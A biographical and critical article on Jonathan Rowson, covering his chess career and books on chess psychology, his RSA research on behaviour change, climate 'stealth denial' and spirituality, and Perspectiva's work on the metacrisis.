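# Jonathan Rowson: chess grandmaster, RSA researcher and co-founder of Perspectiva

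## Chess career and what he wrote about the game

Jonathan Rowson (born 18 April 1977 in Aberdeen) is a Scottish chess grandmaster, author and researcher who won the British Championship in 2004, 2005 and 2006. Most of his later work is outside chess. At the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) in London, he directed the Social Brain Centre, a research group on behaviour, climate change and spirituality. In 2016 he and Tomas Björkman founded Perspectiva, a London research charity.

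For about a decade he alternated between chess and universities. According to New Republic of the Heart's biography, he went from Aberdeen Grammar School to the international tournament circuit, and then to Keble College, Oxford, where he took a first-class degree in politics, philosophy and economics in 1999. He then spent three more years as a chess professional, took a master's in Mind, Brain and Education at Harvard, and completed a doctorate on wisdom at Bristol in 2008. He won all three of his British titles while working on the doctorate. VBQ Speakers' *Jonathan Rowson* dates his time at the RSA to 2009–2016 and reports that he calls himself an "expert generalist".

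Grandmaster is the highest title that FIDE, the international chess federation, gives to players apart from world champion. To earn it, a player must collect norms, which are tournament results of grandmaster standard against a field that includes at least three grandmasters. A rating is a number that rises when a player scores more than expected given the opponents' strength and falls when the player scores less. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64% of the available game points.

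### The playing record

Rowson became an International Master, one rank below grandmaster, in 1995. The Independent's *Games* column reported that he took silver at the 1997 European Under-20 Championship, behind Dmitry Tyomkin of Israel. He earned his first norm by winning the Hampstead International and his second, according to Chess Scotland, by scoring an unbeaten 7 out of 9 in the Four Nations Chess League, a British team competition.

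Rowson earned his third grandmaster norm at the Scottish Championship in Edinburgh in July 1999, the same month as his Oxford result. The organisers had invited an English grandmaster, Aaron Summerscale, to bring the number of grandmasters in the field up to the required three. According to The Independent's *Chess* column, they did so with Rowson particularly in mind. He shared first place with Summerscale and became Scotland's third grandmaster. His notes to one of the games, published by Chess Scotland, describe the pressure. A bulletin in front of him predicted in bold capitals that one point from two games would almost certainly bring him the title, and a worried crowd had gathered round the board. He then had to decide whether to sacrifice a knight, and he chose to do so.

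Rowson shared first place at the Canadian Open in 2000, according to *Jonathan Rowson*, a player page compiled by Chess Scotland's historian, Alan McGowan. At the 2002 World Open in Philadelphia, which drew over 1,000 players, he went unbeaten and scored 7 out of 9 to finish in a nine-way tie for first, worth $3,500 to each player according to Chess Scotland. At Hastings in 2003–04, he and the Greek grandmaster Vasilios Kotronias tied for first with 6 out of 9. ChessBase's *Scottish champion wins Hastings* (2004) describes this as the best result a Scot had ever had there. Rowson's last big win came in May 2008 at Capo d'Orso in Sardinia, where he took first place outright with 7½ out of 9, according to Chess Scotland's *Porto Mannu* (2008). Peter Doggers covered the win for a chess news site in *Rowson wins 2nd Capo d'Orso*.

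Rowson's main achievement as a player was winning the British Championship three years in a row, from 2004 to 2006. He scored 8½ out of 11 each time, losing one game. In 2004 he became the first Scot to win since 1946. His loss in 2005 came in the second round against Timothy Woodward, who was rated nearly 300 points below him. In 2006 he won his last four games, including a final-round decider against the grandmaster Jonathan Parker. According to Chess Scotland's *Smith & Williamson British Chess Championships 2006* (2006), nobody had won three in a row since Jonathan Penrose in 1969.

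Britain could have assembled stronger fields for these championships. In *Smith & Williamson British Chess Championships 2004* (2004), Chess Scotland counted only five English grandmasters among the entrants and asked why the others kept staying away despite a £10,000 first prize. A year later, the final standings in ChessBase's *British and French championships* (2005) showed that the closest of Rowson's leading rivals was rated 90 points below him. Rowson's rating, 2599 in July 2005, was the highest of his life and placed him 139th in the world. It was one point short of 2600, which no Scot had then reached.

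Rowson also helped the world champion Viswanathan Anand in 2008, though on a smaller scale than biographies might suggest when they place him on Anand's "analytical team". Anand defended his title that October in Bonn with four "seconds", assistants who worked up to 18 hours a day on new opening moves, and Rowson was not one of them. After the match, Anand talked about the four at length to the journalist Rakesh Rao and added that he had also worked with Rowson "a bit".

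In a passage quoted in the Kirkus review *The Moves That Matter*, Rowson wrote that he is probably the strongest player Scotland has produced, but that this is "a bit like being the highest mountain in Kansas". He was still playing league games in the autumn of 2022, according to the Chessgames.com page *Jonathan Rowson*.

### Errors that start in the player

Rowson's first book, *Understanding the Grünfeld* (1998), is a guide to one opening, or system of starting moves. His second, *The Seven Deadly Chess Sins* (2000), is about why players who know better still make bad moves.

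Psychologists had studied chess for decades, chiefly through memory. In the classic experiment, a master who sees a position for a few seconds can rebuild it from memory far more accurately than a beginner can, but most of this advantage disappears when the same pieces are placed at random. Rowson thought this research left out much of what happens in a real game. Exeter Chess Club's *The Seven Deadly Chess Books* shows him quoting with approval the earlier writers William Hartston and Peter Wason, who held that "hopes and fears" often seem to influence the choice of a move, and his seven sins are a catalogue of such influences.

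| Sin | Errors Rowson grouped under it |
|---|---|
| Thinking | Confusion, dependence on familiar patterns, too little faith in intuition |
| Blinking | Missing the moment when a game turns, or the direction in which it is drifting |
| Wanting | Attachment to the result, expectation, carelessness |
| Materialism | Misjudging a position, overlooking threats, undervaluing activity |
| Egoism | Forgetting the opponent, fear, impractical choices |
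| Perfectionism | Running short of time, copying a model that does not fit |
| Looseness | Losing the thread and drifting |

Materialism is the easiest to understand without knowing the game. Each piece has a rough value in points, and a player confused by a complicated position will start counting them, because material is, in Rowson's words, "something we can see, weigh and count". A correct count can still lead to the wrong conclusion, since a piece that cannot move is of little use.

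The chapter on perfectionism gives a fuller example, with Rowson himself as the victim. In Birmingham in April 2000 he played black against the Russian grandmaster Alexander Morozevich, who was rated 2748 to Rowson's 2499. With a gap of that size, the weaker player is expected to score about one point in five games. Their kings were on opposite sides of the board, which usually leads to a race in which each player advances pawns against the other's king and a wasted move can lose the game.

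At move twelve, Rowson remembered a similar position with one white pawn on a different square, and decided that Morozevich had been careless about the difference. He pushed a central pawn one square to attack the white queen. He later wrote that, "for some strange reason", he had wanted to show his much stronger opponent that such small details could not be skipped. Morozevich moved the queen back, but the pawn had been blocking a diagonal that led to Rowson's king. Five moves later Rowson moved a second pawn off the same diagonal, and Morozevich immediately gave check along it with a bishop. Morozevich then advanced his pawns and gave up both bishops to keep the attack going. Rowson resigned after White's 26th move, when two white pawns were one square from the far edge of the board, where a pawn can become a queen.

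The annotations in Exeter Chess Club's copy of the game mark the pawn push as speculative and put the outright mistake three moves later, when Rowson retreated a knight. His wish to correct Morozevich may therefore not have lost him the game, but it led him to push the pawn, and it had little to do with what the position required. Rowson called this the "desire to punish" and wrote that it "leads you to see all sorts of problems and solutions that aren't there".

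A story told by the psychologist Fernand Gobet, himself a strong Swiss player, gives some outside support to the idea that feelings of this kind disrupt calculation. With a grandmaster norm within reach, he felt the pressure, lost the thread and then lost the game. Charness (2019), reviewing the book in which Gobet tells the story, suspected that excitement about the norm takes up working memory the player needs for searching through moves. This hypothesis concerns a single anecdote, but it offers a mechanism for Rowson's sin of "wanting" that psychologists could test.

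Reviewers disagreed about *The Seven Deadly Chess Sins*. John Watson, in The Week in Chess, thought it "easily the leading book on chess psychology" and the most useful, though he admitted that he had not quite finished it. He also complained of far too many quotations and found Rowson's speculations outside chess "a bit embarrassing". Taylor Kingston, the harshest critic, wrote that at worst it was "a pretentious, barely mitigated disaster". The American chess author Jeremy Silman replied that Kingston saw only its flaws, but agreed that an editor could have cut many pages. A passage comparing chess to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle tried Exeter Chess Club's patience.

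None of the reviewers had data on whether readers improved. Kane (2006), in *A review of The Seven Deadly Chess Sins by Jonathan Rowson*, reasoned that the book makes players more aware of their own thinking and that this "must surely" help their results. It may well, but a player can recognise a bad habit after the game and still repeat it the following week. Rowson's next book starts from this difficulty.

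### Knowing and being able

*Chess for Zebras* (2005) grew out of Rowson's teaching. He had watched adult players read book after book without improving, and he thought they were collecting knowledge, meaning facts and principles about positions, when they lacked skill. Skill means making good decisions at the board, with the clock running and nobody to say which principle applies.

His remedy was to do less "study" and more "training", which meant solving problems, playing practice games, or trying to beat a strong computer from a favourable position. A player can read in a book that a position is winning and memorise the verdict in a minute, but winning it against accurate defence takes one good move after another, and most players discover that they cannot find them. Rowson wanted training to push people to the edge of their comfort, where they must take responsibility for hard decisions.

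He went further and argued that the most useful learning in chess is "unlearning". *"Chess for Zebras", a review*, on Chess.com, explains that new ideas do not simply accumulate, because old assumptions get in their way, so a player has to recognise habits of mind as habits before being free to drop them. The book's title fits this argument. It refers to the black and white stripes and also to a saying about hearing hoofbeats and thinking of a zebra, when most people would assume a horse.

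Rowson wanted readers to drop the assumption that White begins with an advantage because he moves first. His example was a 2001 blitz game between two English grandmasters, in which Keith Arkell, playing Black, beat Julian Hodgson. He asked readers to follow it as though they had never heard of White's advantage. After fourteen moves each, the position was exactly symmetrical, with Hodgson to move. Rowson called it "Zugzwang Lite", after the German term for a situation in which a player would be better off not having to move. Although having the move is usually considered good, here White had to commit himself first, and Black could respond to what he saw.

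One fast game is weak evidence against an advantage that is small but consistent across very large collections of games. It works better as an exercise in looking again. Jonathan Levitt praised the book warmly in the *British Chess Magazine*'s *Chess Book Reviews* (2006), but found the part on White and Black the least satisfying of the three. He preferred the first part, on how players absorb chess knowledge and the stories they tell themselves during a game, and expected some of its concepts to enter chess players' vocabulary. Silman, in his review *Chess For Zebras*, was just as enthusiastic but thought many of the ideas "still in a state of flux", and guessed that where readers were confused, Rowson probably was too.

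### From the board to the rest of life

By 2019 Rowson played only occasionally, and *The Moves That Matter* partly explains why. Prospect's *What chess can teach us about life* quotes his phrase "successful underachievement", meaning that he was a strong grandmaster but could not break into the couple of dozen players who make a good living from the game. He had also begun to sense that "the best stories in life were elsewhere". When he told the grandmaster Alexander Baburin that he had learned from a defeat, Baburin replied that this had to stop, because Rowson was there to win.

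The book was 13 years in the making, according to Perpetual Chess Podcast's *Episode 150 GM Jonathan Rowson* (2019), which places its start around the year of his third British title. It has 64 short lessons, one for each square of the board, on subjects from the handshake and changing nappies to power, love and artificial intelligence. In the Publishers Weekly interview *Illusions of Checkmate* (2019), Rowson said that a player trying to make sense of a confusing position echoes a person trying to make sense of the world.

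That differs from the popular claim that chess makes people cleverer. Psychologists call this far transfer, meaning that practice in one field improves performance in a distant one, and the evidence is against it for chess, as it is for music lessons and working-memory training. The memory experiments suggest a reason. If a master's advantage shrinks when the pieces are placed at random, much of the skill must consist of recognising familiar arrangements of pieces, which don't occur outside chess. Rowson's own move from chess into research doesn't show that chess skill transfers, since he also had degrees from Oxford, Harvard and Bristol.

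Chess can teach lessons about life even if skill at the game does not transfer to other activities. Someone who has lost a winning position through vanity can learn from it and may recognise vanity later in a meeting, even if chess has not made them better at meetings. But this also means that Rowson's rating is no reason to accept his lessons, which have to be judged individually. Reviewers found some of them persuasive. In *The Moves That Matter*, his review for *Metapsychology*, Brian Morreale accepted chess as an aid to understanding life. The Kirkus reviewer enjoyed the nappy strategy and the passages on decline and death but found the book "sometimes peppered with platitude". In *Mental gymnastics in a nutshell*, the Free Press Journal's reviewer complained that Rowson opens with a game he played at eight, moves on to the poet Joseph Brodsky and never reveals who won. Prospect's reviewer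 thought the book strongest at its most personal and would have preferred a memoir from which the lessons emerged.

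## Research on wisdom, behaviour and spirituality

Rowson's 2008 doctoral thesis in the social sciences, *From Wisdom Related Knowledge to Wise Acts*, took up the same problem as *Chess for Zebras*, the gap between knowing and doing. According to its subtitle, he aimed to rethink the concept of wisdom to "Improve our Chances of Becoming Wiser". Jonathan Reams summarised the thesis in *A Brief Overview of From Wisdom Related Knowledge to Wise Acts*, published alongside an interview with Rowson in *Studies of Wisdom* (2015), a special issue of Integral Review that Reams co-edited.

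Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin devised a test of what psychologists call "wisdom-related knowledge". People heard about a fictional person with a problem, such as a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to marry at once, and said what that person should consider and do. According to Knowable Magazine's *What is wisdom?*, high scorers saw the larger issues at stake and more than one possible response. They also raised questions to help the character think ahead, while others simply gave instructions. Baltes distinguished this kind of wisdom from intelligence because analytical skill alone does not make a person wise.

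A high score shows that someone can talk sensibly about a stranger's life, but that person may still behave foolishly at home. In Rowson's title, knowledge is only the starting point and wise acts are the goal. The subtitle also implies that a good theory of wisdom should make people more likely to become wiser. Rowson similarly described his subject on the podcast The Great Simplification as "what it means to become wiser". If wisdom is judged by acts, the evidence that someone has become wiser must come from how they handle their own decisions over time.

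That evidence is hard to collect because real decisions differ from person to person, and it can take years to find out whether a decision was wise. Baltes, by contrast, could put the same dilemma to everyone and compare the answers.

Reams's overview raises the further difficulty that wisdom is a pre-modern idea which people now approach with modern tools and try to fit to a postmodern world. The host read this out in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 127*. A religious or philosophical school could once tell its followers what a good life was and judge their wisdom by it, but a psychologist today cannot assume that the people taking a test agree on what a good life is. Rowson told the host that the thesis would become a book at some point.

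### The Social Brain Centre and nudging

The Royal Society for the Encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA) is more than 250 years old and had about 27,000 fellows in 2011. It holds public lectures and runs research projects on social questions. Its Social Brain project began in early 2009 from the premise that people are fundamentally social, and that the idea of a rational individual who decides everything consciously and independently is at best a partial picture. Rowson was a senior researcher on the project in June 2010 and led it by November 2011. The project became the Social Brain Centre in 2012, so the six years of reports mentioned in his biographies include several from before the centre existed.

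Those reports cover an unusual range of subjects for one small research group. Rowson said on The Great Simplification that anyone at the RSA who could raise money for an idea could more or less do what they wanted. He was the principal author of *Connected Communities* (2010), on local social networks, and later wrote about divestment from fossil fuels in *Money Talks* (2015).

When Rowson arrived at the RSA, British policymakers were enthusiastic about nudging, which his colleague Grist (2010) defined as shaping people's choices by changing the context in which they make them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had popularised the idea in their book *Nudge*, and the government had set up a Behavioural Insight Team in the Cabinet Office to apply it. Rowson (2010), in *Changing Behaviour Change*, gave two examples: enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt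 out, and painting "look left" on the road at crossings. He called the approach paternalistic because somebody else has decided what is good for people, and liberal because they can still choose otherwise. He complained that the public learned almost nothing from it. He reasoned that if knowledge is power, knowing how to change one's own behaviour ought to be especially empowering, yet governments were making little effort to share that knowledge.

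He developed the case in *Transforming Behaviour Change* (2011), a report on how to help people make good use of the new science of human nature. It grew out of a keynote talk at Oxford's business school in December 2010. Most of the report is conceptual argument, though it also draws on exploratory work with members of the public, police officers trying to communicate better and taxi drivers trying to save fuel. Rowson wrote on the RSA's website (2011) that he wanted behaviour change to become less like something done to people and more like something done with them.

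Rowson accepted that nudges work on small problems, according to the report's abstract, which is reproduced in Experientia's *Transforming behaviour change*. He called debt, climate change, public health and mental health adaptive challenges, a term from leadership studies for problems that people can solve only by changing their own habits and priorities, unlike technical faults that an expert can repair. His alternative to nudges was reflexivity, in which people learn how habits, other people and the limits of attention shape their behaviour, and then behave differently because of that awareness. For example, a taxi driver who understands how a habit forms can decide which driving habits to replace. Rowson recommended spreading this learning through three areas of daily life (habits, attention and decisions) and proposed the Social Brain Centre as the place to do it.

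His own example of pensions counts against part of this argument. Britain began automatic enrolment in workplace pensions in 2012, and participation rose steeply without workers having to reflect. Few people would consider saving for old age a minor problem. Later research supports him on a different point. Banerjee (2023) reported in *Behavioural public policies for the social brain* that some nudges are limited in scale, and proposed paying more attention to how behaviour spreads between people. But this is not evidence that reflection works on a larger scale, and reflection requires much more effort from busy people.

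### Brains as explanations

The report's subtitle, *Beyond Nudge and Neuromania*, borrows "neuromania" from Raymond Tallis, a critic of brain-based accounts of human life. The word means completely identifying people with their brains and hoping that brain science will tell us how to live. Rowson shared much of Tallis's worry. He described neuroscience as a powerful new card in the deck of explanations, but "not a trump card", and wanted people to treat it as a prompt to think about themselves, not as an authority that settles moral or political questions.

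He gave three reasons for caution. First, people may use the prestige of natural science to dress up old value judgements. Second, people find explanations more convincing when they mention the brain. In a well-known 2008 study, references to neuroscience had this effect even when they explained nothing. Third, saying that a brain thinks or decides credits a part with what only the whole person can do, a mistake that the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker call the mereological fallacy.

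The 2008 finding also creates a problem for Rowson's method. He hoped to use the public's fascination with brains to get people to reflect, but it could also leave them feeling enlightened by an explanation that had taught them nothing. To find out which had happened, researchers would have to compare how people behaved after taking part in such sessions with how similar people behaved who had not taken part.

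Rowson nevertheless gave a great deal of attention to one very ambitious explanation based on the brain. In *The Master and His Emissary* (2009), the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist argued that the two hemispheres attend to the world differently and that the imbalance between them has shaped Western history. The hypothesis runs roughly as follows:

- Both hemispheres contribute to everything a person does, but in different ways. The left deals in abstractions, words and things to be used, while the right takes in context and the whole.
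- The right hemisphere should be in charge, like a master who sends out an emissary for particular jobs. Rowson's own illustration is a thinker who grasps a large question first and can then tell which specialist to consult.
- The products of the left hemisphere spread more easily through a culture because people can state and measure them. In the RSA's *The Master and His Emissary* (2010), Rowson cited the saying "What gets measured gets done".
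- A culture full of such products encourages still more thinking of the same kind. The left hemisphere does not correct the drift, because it is largely unaware of how partial its view is.

The RSA examined the idea through a long dialogue between Rowson and McGilchrist, which then informed a workshop for policymakers, journalists and academics in November 2012. According to Integral Options' *Divided Brain, Divided World* (2013), the workshop also marked the project's change into the Social Brain Centre. The resulting report, the RSA's *Divided Brain, Divided World* (2013), included written reflections from participants. In its introduction, Rowson suggested that a "literal loss of perspective" might underlie the failure to learn from the financial crash, the neglect of climate change and the rise in mental health conditions.

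The most familiar scientific objection to McGilchrist's account is that both hemispheres take part in language, imagery and every other activity once assigned to one side. In *Can the divided brain tell us anything*, he accepts this and replies that the hemispheres differ in how they do things. In *A Revolution in Thought?*, he also rejects the popular idea that the left brain is dependable and unemotional. His reply answers the objection about shared activities, and some differences between the hemispheres are well established. In most people the left hemisphere dominates speech, and damage to the right often leaves a patient unaware of one side of space.

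However, a manner of attending is harder to test than a function. Much of the classic evidence comes from patients who had strokes or whose hemispheres were surgically separated. The hemispheres of a healthy brain constantly exchange signals, so what one does in isolation may be a poor guide to what it normally contributes.

The largest gap in the argument is the step from the brain to history. Nobody has measured whether Europeans rely on the left hemisphere more than they did 500 years ago, and the financial crash has ordinary explanations in debt, incentives and weak regulation. Prospect illustrated the theory with Charles Darwin, who complained that he had lost all pleasure in poetry and that his mind had become a machine for "grinding general laws" out of facts. The story fits McGilchrist's account, but decades spent on one kind of work could explain it equally well. Rowson's third warning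 also applies, because saying that a hemisphere has a "world view" credits part of a brain with something that belongs to a person. The contrast between narrow and broad attention may still be useful to people who doubt the anatomical claims.

### Stealth denial

Rowson's main report on climate change, *A New Agenda on Climate Change* (2013), appeared in December 2013. Its question was why people in Britain who accepted the science did so little about it and put so little pressure on politicians. He combined an analysis of economics, energy and behaviour with a YouGov poll of 2,024 adults that the RSA had commissioned. The main results are in the RSA's *Climate change message should be less green to overcome Britain's stealth denial* (2013):

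| Finding | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| In "stealth denial" about climate change | 64% |
| Agreed that their own actions were part of the problem | 37% |
| Thought economic growth should be a priority even if action on climate change suffered | 61% |
| Said their own standard of living mattered more than climate change | 72% |
| Said climate change mattered more than their own standard of living | 16% |

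Someone in stealth denial accepts that human activity is changing the climate but does not accept the responsibilities that follow. Rowson counted himself among such people in a 2013 post for the RSA, *To know and not to act, is not to know*. He wrote that open deniers are at least consistent, and proposed paying more attention to people who accept the moral case for action and "continue to live as though it were not there". The post's title comes from the Neo-Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming and summarises the problem Rowson addressed in his doctorate.

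In *A New Agenda on Climate Change*, he recommended that campaigners stop presenting climate change as a green issue and that the public demand leadership from politicians and businesses. The report's subtitle also calls for "winding down on fossil fuels". Britain was trying to cut its emissions while extracting as much oil and gas as it could, and the RSA's summary of the report suggests that stealth denial may help sustain such contradictions.

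"Denial" is a strong word for some of these answers. A person who puts their standard of living first may understand the problem well but have different priorities. Another may doubt that one household's emissions make any difference, and be nearly right. The poll shows a wide gap between belief and commitment, but Rowson's explanation for it is an interpretation. The cause matters because facing up to denial would do little for someone who has already considered the sacrifices and decided against making them.

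Open opposition has also grown since then. King's College London's *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies*, a survey of 4,027 people in August 2025, found that 26% thought Britain did not need to reach net zero by 2050 or should have no such target, up from 9% in an earlier survey. Still, 64% wanted to meet the target by 2050 or sooner, so the group that Rowson wanted to mobilise remains large, but campaigners now have more reason to argue with opponents as well.

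### *Spiritualise*

Rowson's third major report, *Spiritualise*, came out in December 2014. In it, he asked whether spirituality could help with public problems such as climate change, inequality and political alienation, and whether the idea was coherent enough to try. About 300 people took part over two years, including atheists, agnostics and members of various faiths. The report is about 40,000 words long. The Templeton Foundation paid part of the cost, according to Church Times' *Spiritual elements of the world's problems are 'not adequately addressed'* (2015).

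Rowson's main claim was that the long quarrel between religion and aggressive secularism had pushed the spiritual out of public life. He used "spiritual" mainly to mean a concern with what he called our "ground" as opposed to our "place". Place is a person's position among other people, such as a job or a reputation, while ground is the more basic fact of being alive, with a body, attachments to others and a death to come. *Why our politics needs to be more spiritual*, in *Prospect*, argues that it is a problem in itself that such fundamental features of life seem private or niche, because serious social change may depend on the motives people find in them.

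In *The Brains Behind Spirituality* (2013), an essay written during the project and reposted on the Integral Options blog, Rowson wrote that the spiritual injunction is chiefly an experiential one, to know oneself as fully as possible. For many people, this means beginning to see beyond the ego. He therefore recommended giving spiritual practice and experience a recognised place in public discussion. He added a chapter to the second edition of *Spiritualise* on how spiritual sensibility bears on political imagination.

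One objection is that "spirituality" is too vague a word for public policy. Unlike meditation classes or hospices, it would have to be defined before a minister could fund it, and people who use the word may have little in common. Rowson conceded much of this in a talk that EarthSayers lists as *Jonathan Rowson on Spirituality*, where he said that "spiritual" means too much to some people and too little to others, and that it can suggest anything from psychological depth to capitalist exploitation.

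His reply appears as a heading in the report: "Spirituality needs definition, but it doesn't need a definition". In other words, the term needs a clear outline but not a single agreed formula, and he drew that outline through contrasts. In his account, spirituality has more to do with meaning than with happiness. It is distinct from religion, though he thought that "spiritual but not religious" might be a wrong turn. The Tablet's *Major study calls for spirituality in public life* quotes his reason: religions are the particular "cultural, doctrinal and institutional expressions" of spiritual needs. Someone who rejects all of those expressions may have trouble meeting the needs.

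The reply works better for public debate than for policy. Citizens argue usefully about justice and freedom without agreed definitions, and they could discuss the spiritual in the same way, but a government department needs to know whether a programme has worked. Wellbeing was once a vague word, but British statisticians now measure it by asking people how satisfied, happy and anxious they are and how worthwhile their lives feel. *Spiritualise* offers no comparable measure, and Rowson might well have thought one irrelevant.

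Another criticism concerned the report's prominent use of a Buddhist text, the *Ariyapariyesanā Sutta*, in what *The Uses of Philology* calls an "unusual version" of the Buddha's message. The paper questions why the RSA presented these ideas as the Buddha's when it also credited them to Heidegger and others. The ideas may be sound whoever had them first, but whether they were the Buddha's affects how much support Buddhist tradition gives them.

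According to Perspectiva's account of its origins, the report's impact exceeded expectations, with many influential people "coming out" to acknowledge that the inner life matters in politics. Rowson spent the last part of his time at the RSA on a public project that divided climate change into seven dimensions: science, law, technology, money, democracy, culture and behaviour. He later said on The Great Simplification that his work on climate and his work on spirituality had turned out to be about the same thing, "somehow making contact with reality".

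## Perspectiva and the idea of the metacrisis

Towards the end of his time at the RSA, Rowson wanted an institution where he could work on global problems and the inner life together. In the second half of 2015 he began talking to Tomas Björkman, a Swedish entrepreneur and social theorist who hosted retreats on social change. According to Perspectiva's account of its origins, Björkman had noticed that people at these retreats relied on reason and evidence in formal meetings, but in small groups became curious about longing, ultimate ends and personal change. The two men suspected that many campaigning organisations avoided such subjects to look serious.

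They founded Perspectiva as a charity in 2016. Rowson said on The Great Simplification (2024) that Björkman gave him enough "runway" to leave the RSA before he could raise money himself. Most of its income has come from philanthropic trusts, including the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, the Friends Provident Foundation and the Templeton Foundation. Perspectiva also has what it calls a strategic partnership with the Fetzer Institute, an American foundation.

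In 2018 Rowson held an Open Society Fellowship, a grant from George Soros's Open Society Foundations, and spent part of the fellowship in Sarajevo. In *Tasting the Pickle*, Rowson (2021) recalled learning there how easily war can follow when a shared sense of "we" breaks into "them and us".

The charity's registered name is Perspectives on Systems, Souls and Society. Systems are the external world of economies, ecology and technology, souls are people's inner lives, and society is the shared world of language, images and meaning. In *Perspectiva in 10 Premises*, a statement of purpose based on a talk he gave in June 2023, Rowson compares this scheme with the threefold divisions of reality proposed by philosophers such as Karl Popper and Jürgen Habermas. In his slides for the talk, he asks where climate change is. Under this scheme, it is in the atmosphere and the power stations, in a person's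 dread or indifference, and in public arguments about who should pay. Rowson complains that people rarely discuss the three together.

Perspectiva calls itself a community of "expert generalists". Rowson told The Great Simplification that universities reward people for narrowing their subject until they are the best at it, but that in turbulent times someone has to combine what the specialists know. He thinks an expert generalist must have mastered at least one thing, whether chess, energy economics or looking after dogs, because people who have become experts themselves have a "nose" for expertise elsewhere. The evidence against far transfer, the carrying over of skill from one field to a very different one, is a reason for caution, since mastering one field may make people better judges of another or may only make them more confident.

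### Books, a festival and the antidebate

Perspectiva had published seven books by 2024. The most prestigious was *The Matter with Things*, in which McGilchrist extended his hemisphere hypothesis. Rowson said the charity was merely "there to catch it when it fell". Perspectiva also runs the Realisation Festival, an annual gathering "for the soul" at St Giles House in Dorset, and Emerge, a website and network for people interested in social transformation.

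Its most distinctive invention is the antidebate. Participants help to choose the question, make the case for discussing it and vote, whereas in an ordinary debate the organisers set a motion and two sides try to defeat each other. The participants then explore the winning question through argument, metaphor, feelings and movement around the room, while trying to remain intellectually rigorous.

On The Great Simplification podcast, Rowson described a discussion about climate change in which participants chose the contention that humanity is too weak to solve the climate crisis. Some thought it finally named the problem, while others hated it so much that they wanted to challenge it. They then had to work out what weakness meant and whether it applied to themselves. Rowson contrasted this with a "get the bastards conversation" about fossil fuel companies.

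Perspectiva also uses constellations, a technique from therapy in which people stand in for the parts of a problem and report how their bodies feel. At an RSA session before Perspectiva existed, a climate campaigner was uneasy about treating the fossil fuel industry as an enemy. The facilitator asked the man standing in for the industry to say "I am evil". That felt like nonsense to him, but "I am the past" felt about right. The campaigner found this cathartic, and it may have changed how she approached her work. The man was reporting his own feelings, so the exercise is not evidence about oil companies.

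### How the wording changed

Rowson did not invent the word "metacrisis". *Metacrisis*, an overview of the idea on the newsletter The Wide Angle, cites an early use in a 2011 paper by the economists David Lane and Dimitri van der Leeuw, who blamed several global crises on how society organises innovation. In 2015 the editors of an academic anthology gave the word a more inward meaning, arguing that the crises also involve people's worldviews, religious lives and ways of making sense of events.

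Rowson (2020), in *How to Think About the Meta-Crisis without Getting Too Excited*, began by separating three terms. An emergency requires people to act quickly, and a crisis requires them to transform the system in which they act. The meta-crisis is "the tenacity of our inertia", meaning whatever in people's minds and cultures stops them from doing either. He also gave each spelling its own shade of meaning:

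- "Meta-crisis", with a hyphen, is for systems that undermine themselves.
- "Metacrisis" is for the single crisis that drives the others.
- "Meta crisis", as two words, is for a failure to question the terms of an argument. During the Brexit debate, for example, people constantly called proposals democratic or undemocratic but almost never discussed what democracy might mean.

He conceded that the term was "a little too clever for its own good" and worked better for analysis than for rallying people.

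*Tasting the Pickle*, published three months later, is much longer and more personal. The pickle is the whole predicament, including the pandemic, and tasting it means working out what it implies for one's own life. Rowson sorted the meta-crisis into four broad patterns, concerning collective identity, understanding, education and imagination. He warned that trying to define it as a single notion was "a kind of trap".

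In Perspectiva's *Prefixing the World* (2023), Rowson defined the metacrisis as "the historically specific threat to truth, beauty, and goodness" that results from "our persistent misunderstanding, misvaluing, and misappropriating of reality", though he noted that the definition might change. He added that the metacrisis lies within and between all the major crises, as a "multi-faceted delusion" produced by the exhaustion of modernity. Modernity here means the past four to six centuries and their faith in science, reason and progress.

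In 2020, an underlying cause was only one of several meanings of "metacrisis", but by 2023 it was central to the definition. This made the claim bolder. Habits of mind plausibly slow the response to climate change, but it is much harder to show that a misreading of reality underlies climate change, war and inequality alike.

### Ten flavours

The ten "flavours" in *Tasting the Pickle* are different views of one predicament:

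| Flavour | What Rowson thinks has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Cosmopolitics | There is no global "we" capable of acting |
| World systems | People do not connect crises that have a common source |
| History | Culture has not found a way beyond modernity and the postmodern critique of it |
| Education | People are failing to learn how to learn |
| Ideology | Systems of ideas such as liberalism undermine themselves |
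| Knowledge | Rival accounts of the world have become part of the problem |
| Design | Rivalry and technology are driving civilisation to destroy itself |
| Consciousness | People's thoughts, values and actions do not fit together, and they cannot see why |
| Arts and humanities | Shared assumptions limit what people can imagine |
| Cosmovision (a view of humanity's place in the universe) | People use spirituality to avoid other problems, or disregard it entirely |

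The flavour of ideology draws on critics of liberalism such as the political theorist Patrick Deneen, who argues that liberalism's success caused its failure. In his account, liberal states protected individuals so thoroughly that they weakened the institutions between a person and the government, leaving citizens both more isolated and more dependent on the state.

On knowledge, Rowson borrows a friend's variation on the saying that the map is not the territory: "the territory is full of maps". People disagree about whether climate change is challenging, grim or apocalyptic, and their disagreement is part of what makes it hard to tackle. Another expert report would add one more interpretation. Rowson's ten flavours are also a map, which is awkward for him, and he jokes about his weakness for making maps.

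The flavour of arts and humanities depends on a distinction between the imagination, a human capacity, and the imaginary, the shared assumptions within which people imagine. Anyone can picture the end of the world because films have supplied the images, but the end of capitalism is harder to picture because capitalism has shaped the assumptions people would use to imagine it.

### Polycrisis and generator functions

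A polycrisis is a situation in which several systems fail at once and make one another worse. The historian Adam Tooze popularised the word, and Rowson's standard example is the pandemic, when relieving one system could easily burden another. Governments closed schools and businesses to protect health. Parents with children at home struggled to work, which added to the economic damage, and lost lessons and income increased the pressure to reopen while hospitals were still full.

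Reading the same events as a metacrisis means also asking what people thought health, schooling and work were for. Someone who values school mainly for exam results might accept online lessons for longer than someone who thinks children need one another's company. The extra question is useful because a diagram of the three systems cannot settle that disagreement. In *Tasting the Pickle*, Rowson called the pandemic a "reckoning" that made familiar truths real to millions of people, among them their own mortality, their dependence on strangers and the value of care.

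He also expected that the longer the disruption lasted, the stranger it would feel to want to return to normal. But schools, offices and airports filled up again, and most of the millions of people who had felt their interdependence first-hand went back to living much as before. This suggests that insight needs something more, such as new institutions or incentives, to change a society.

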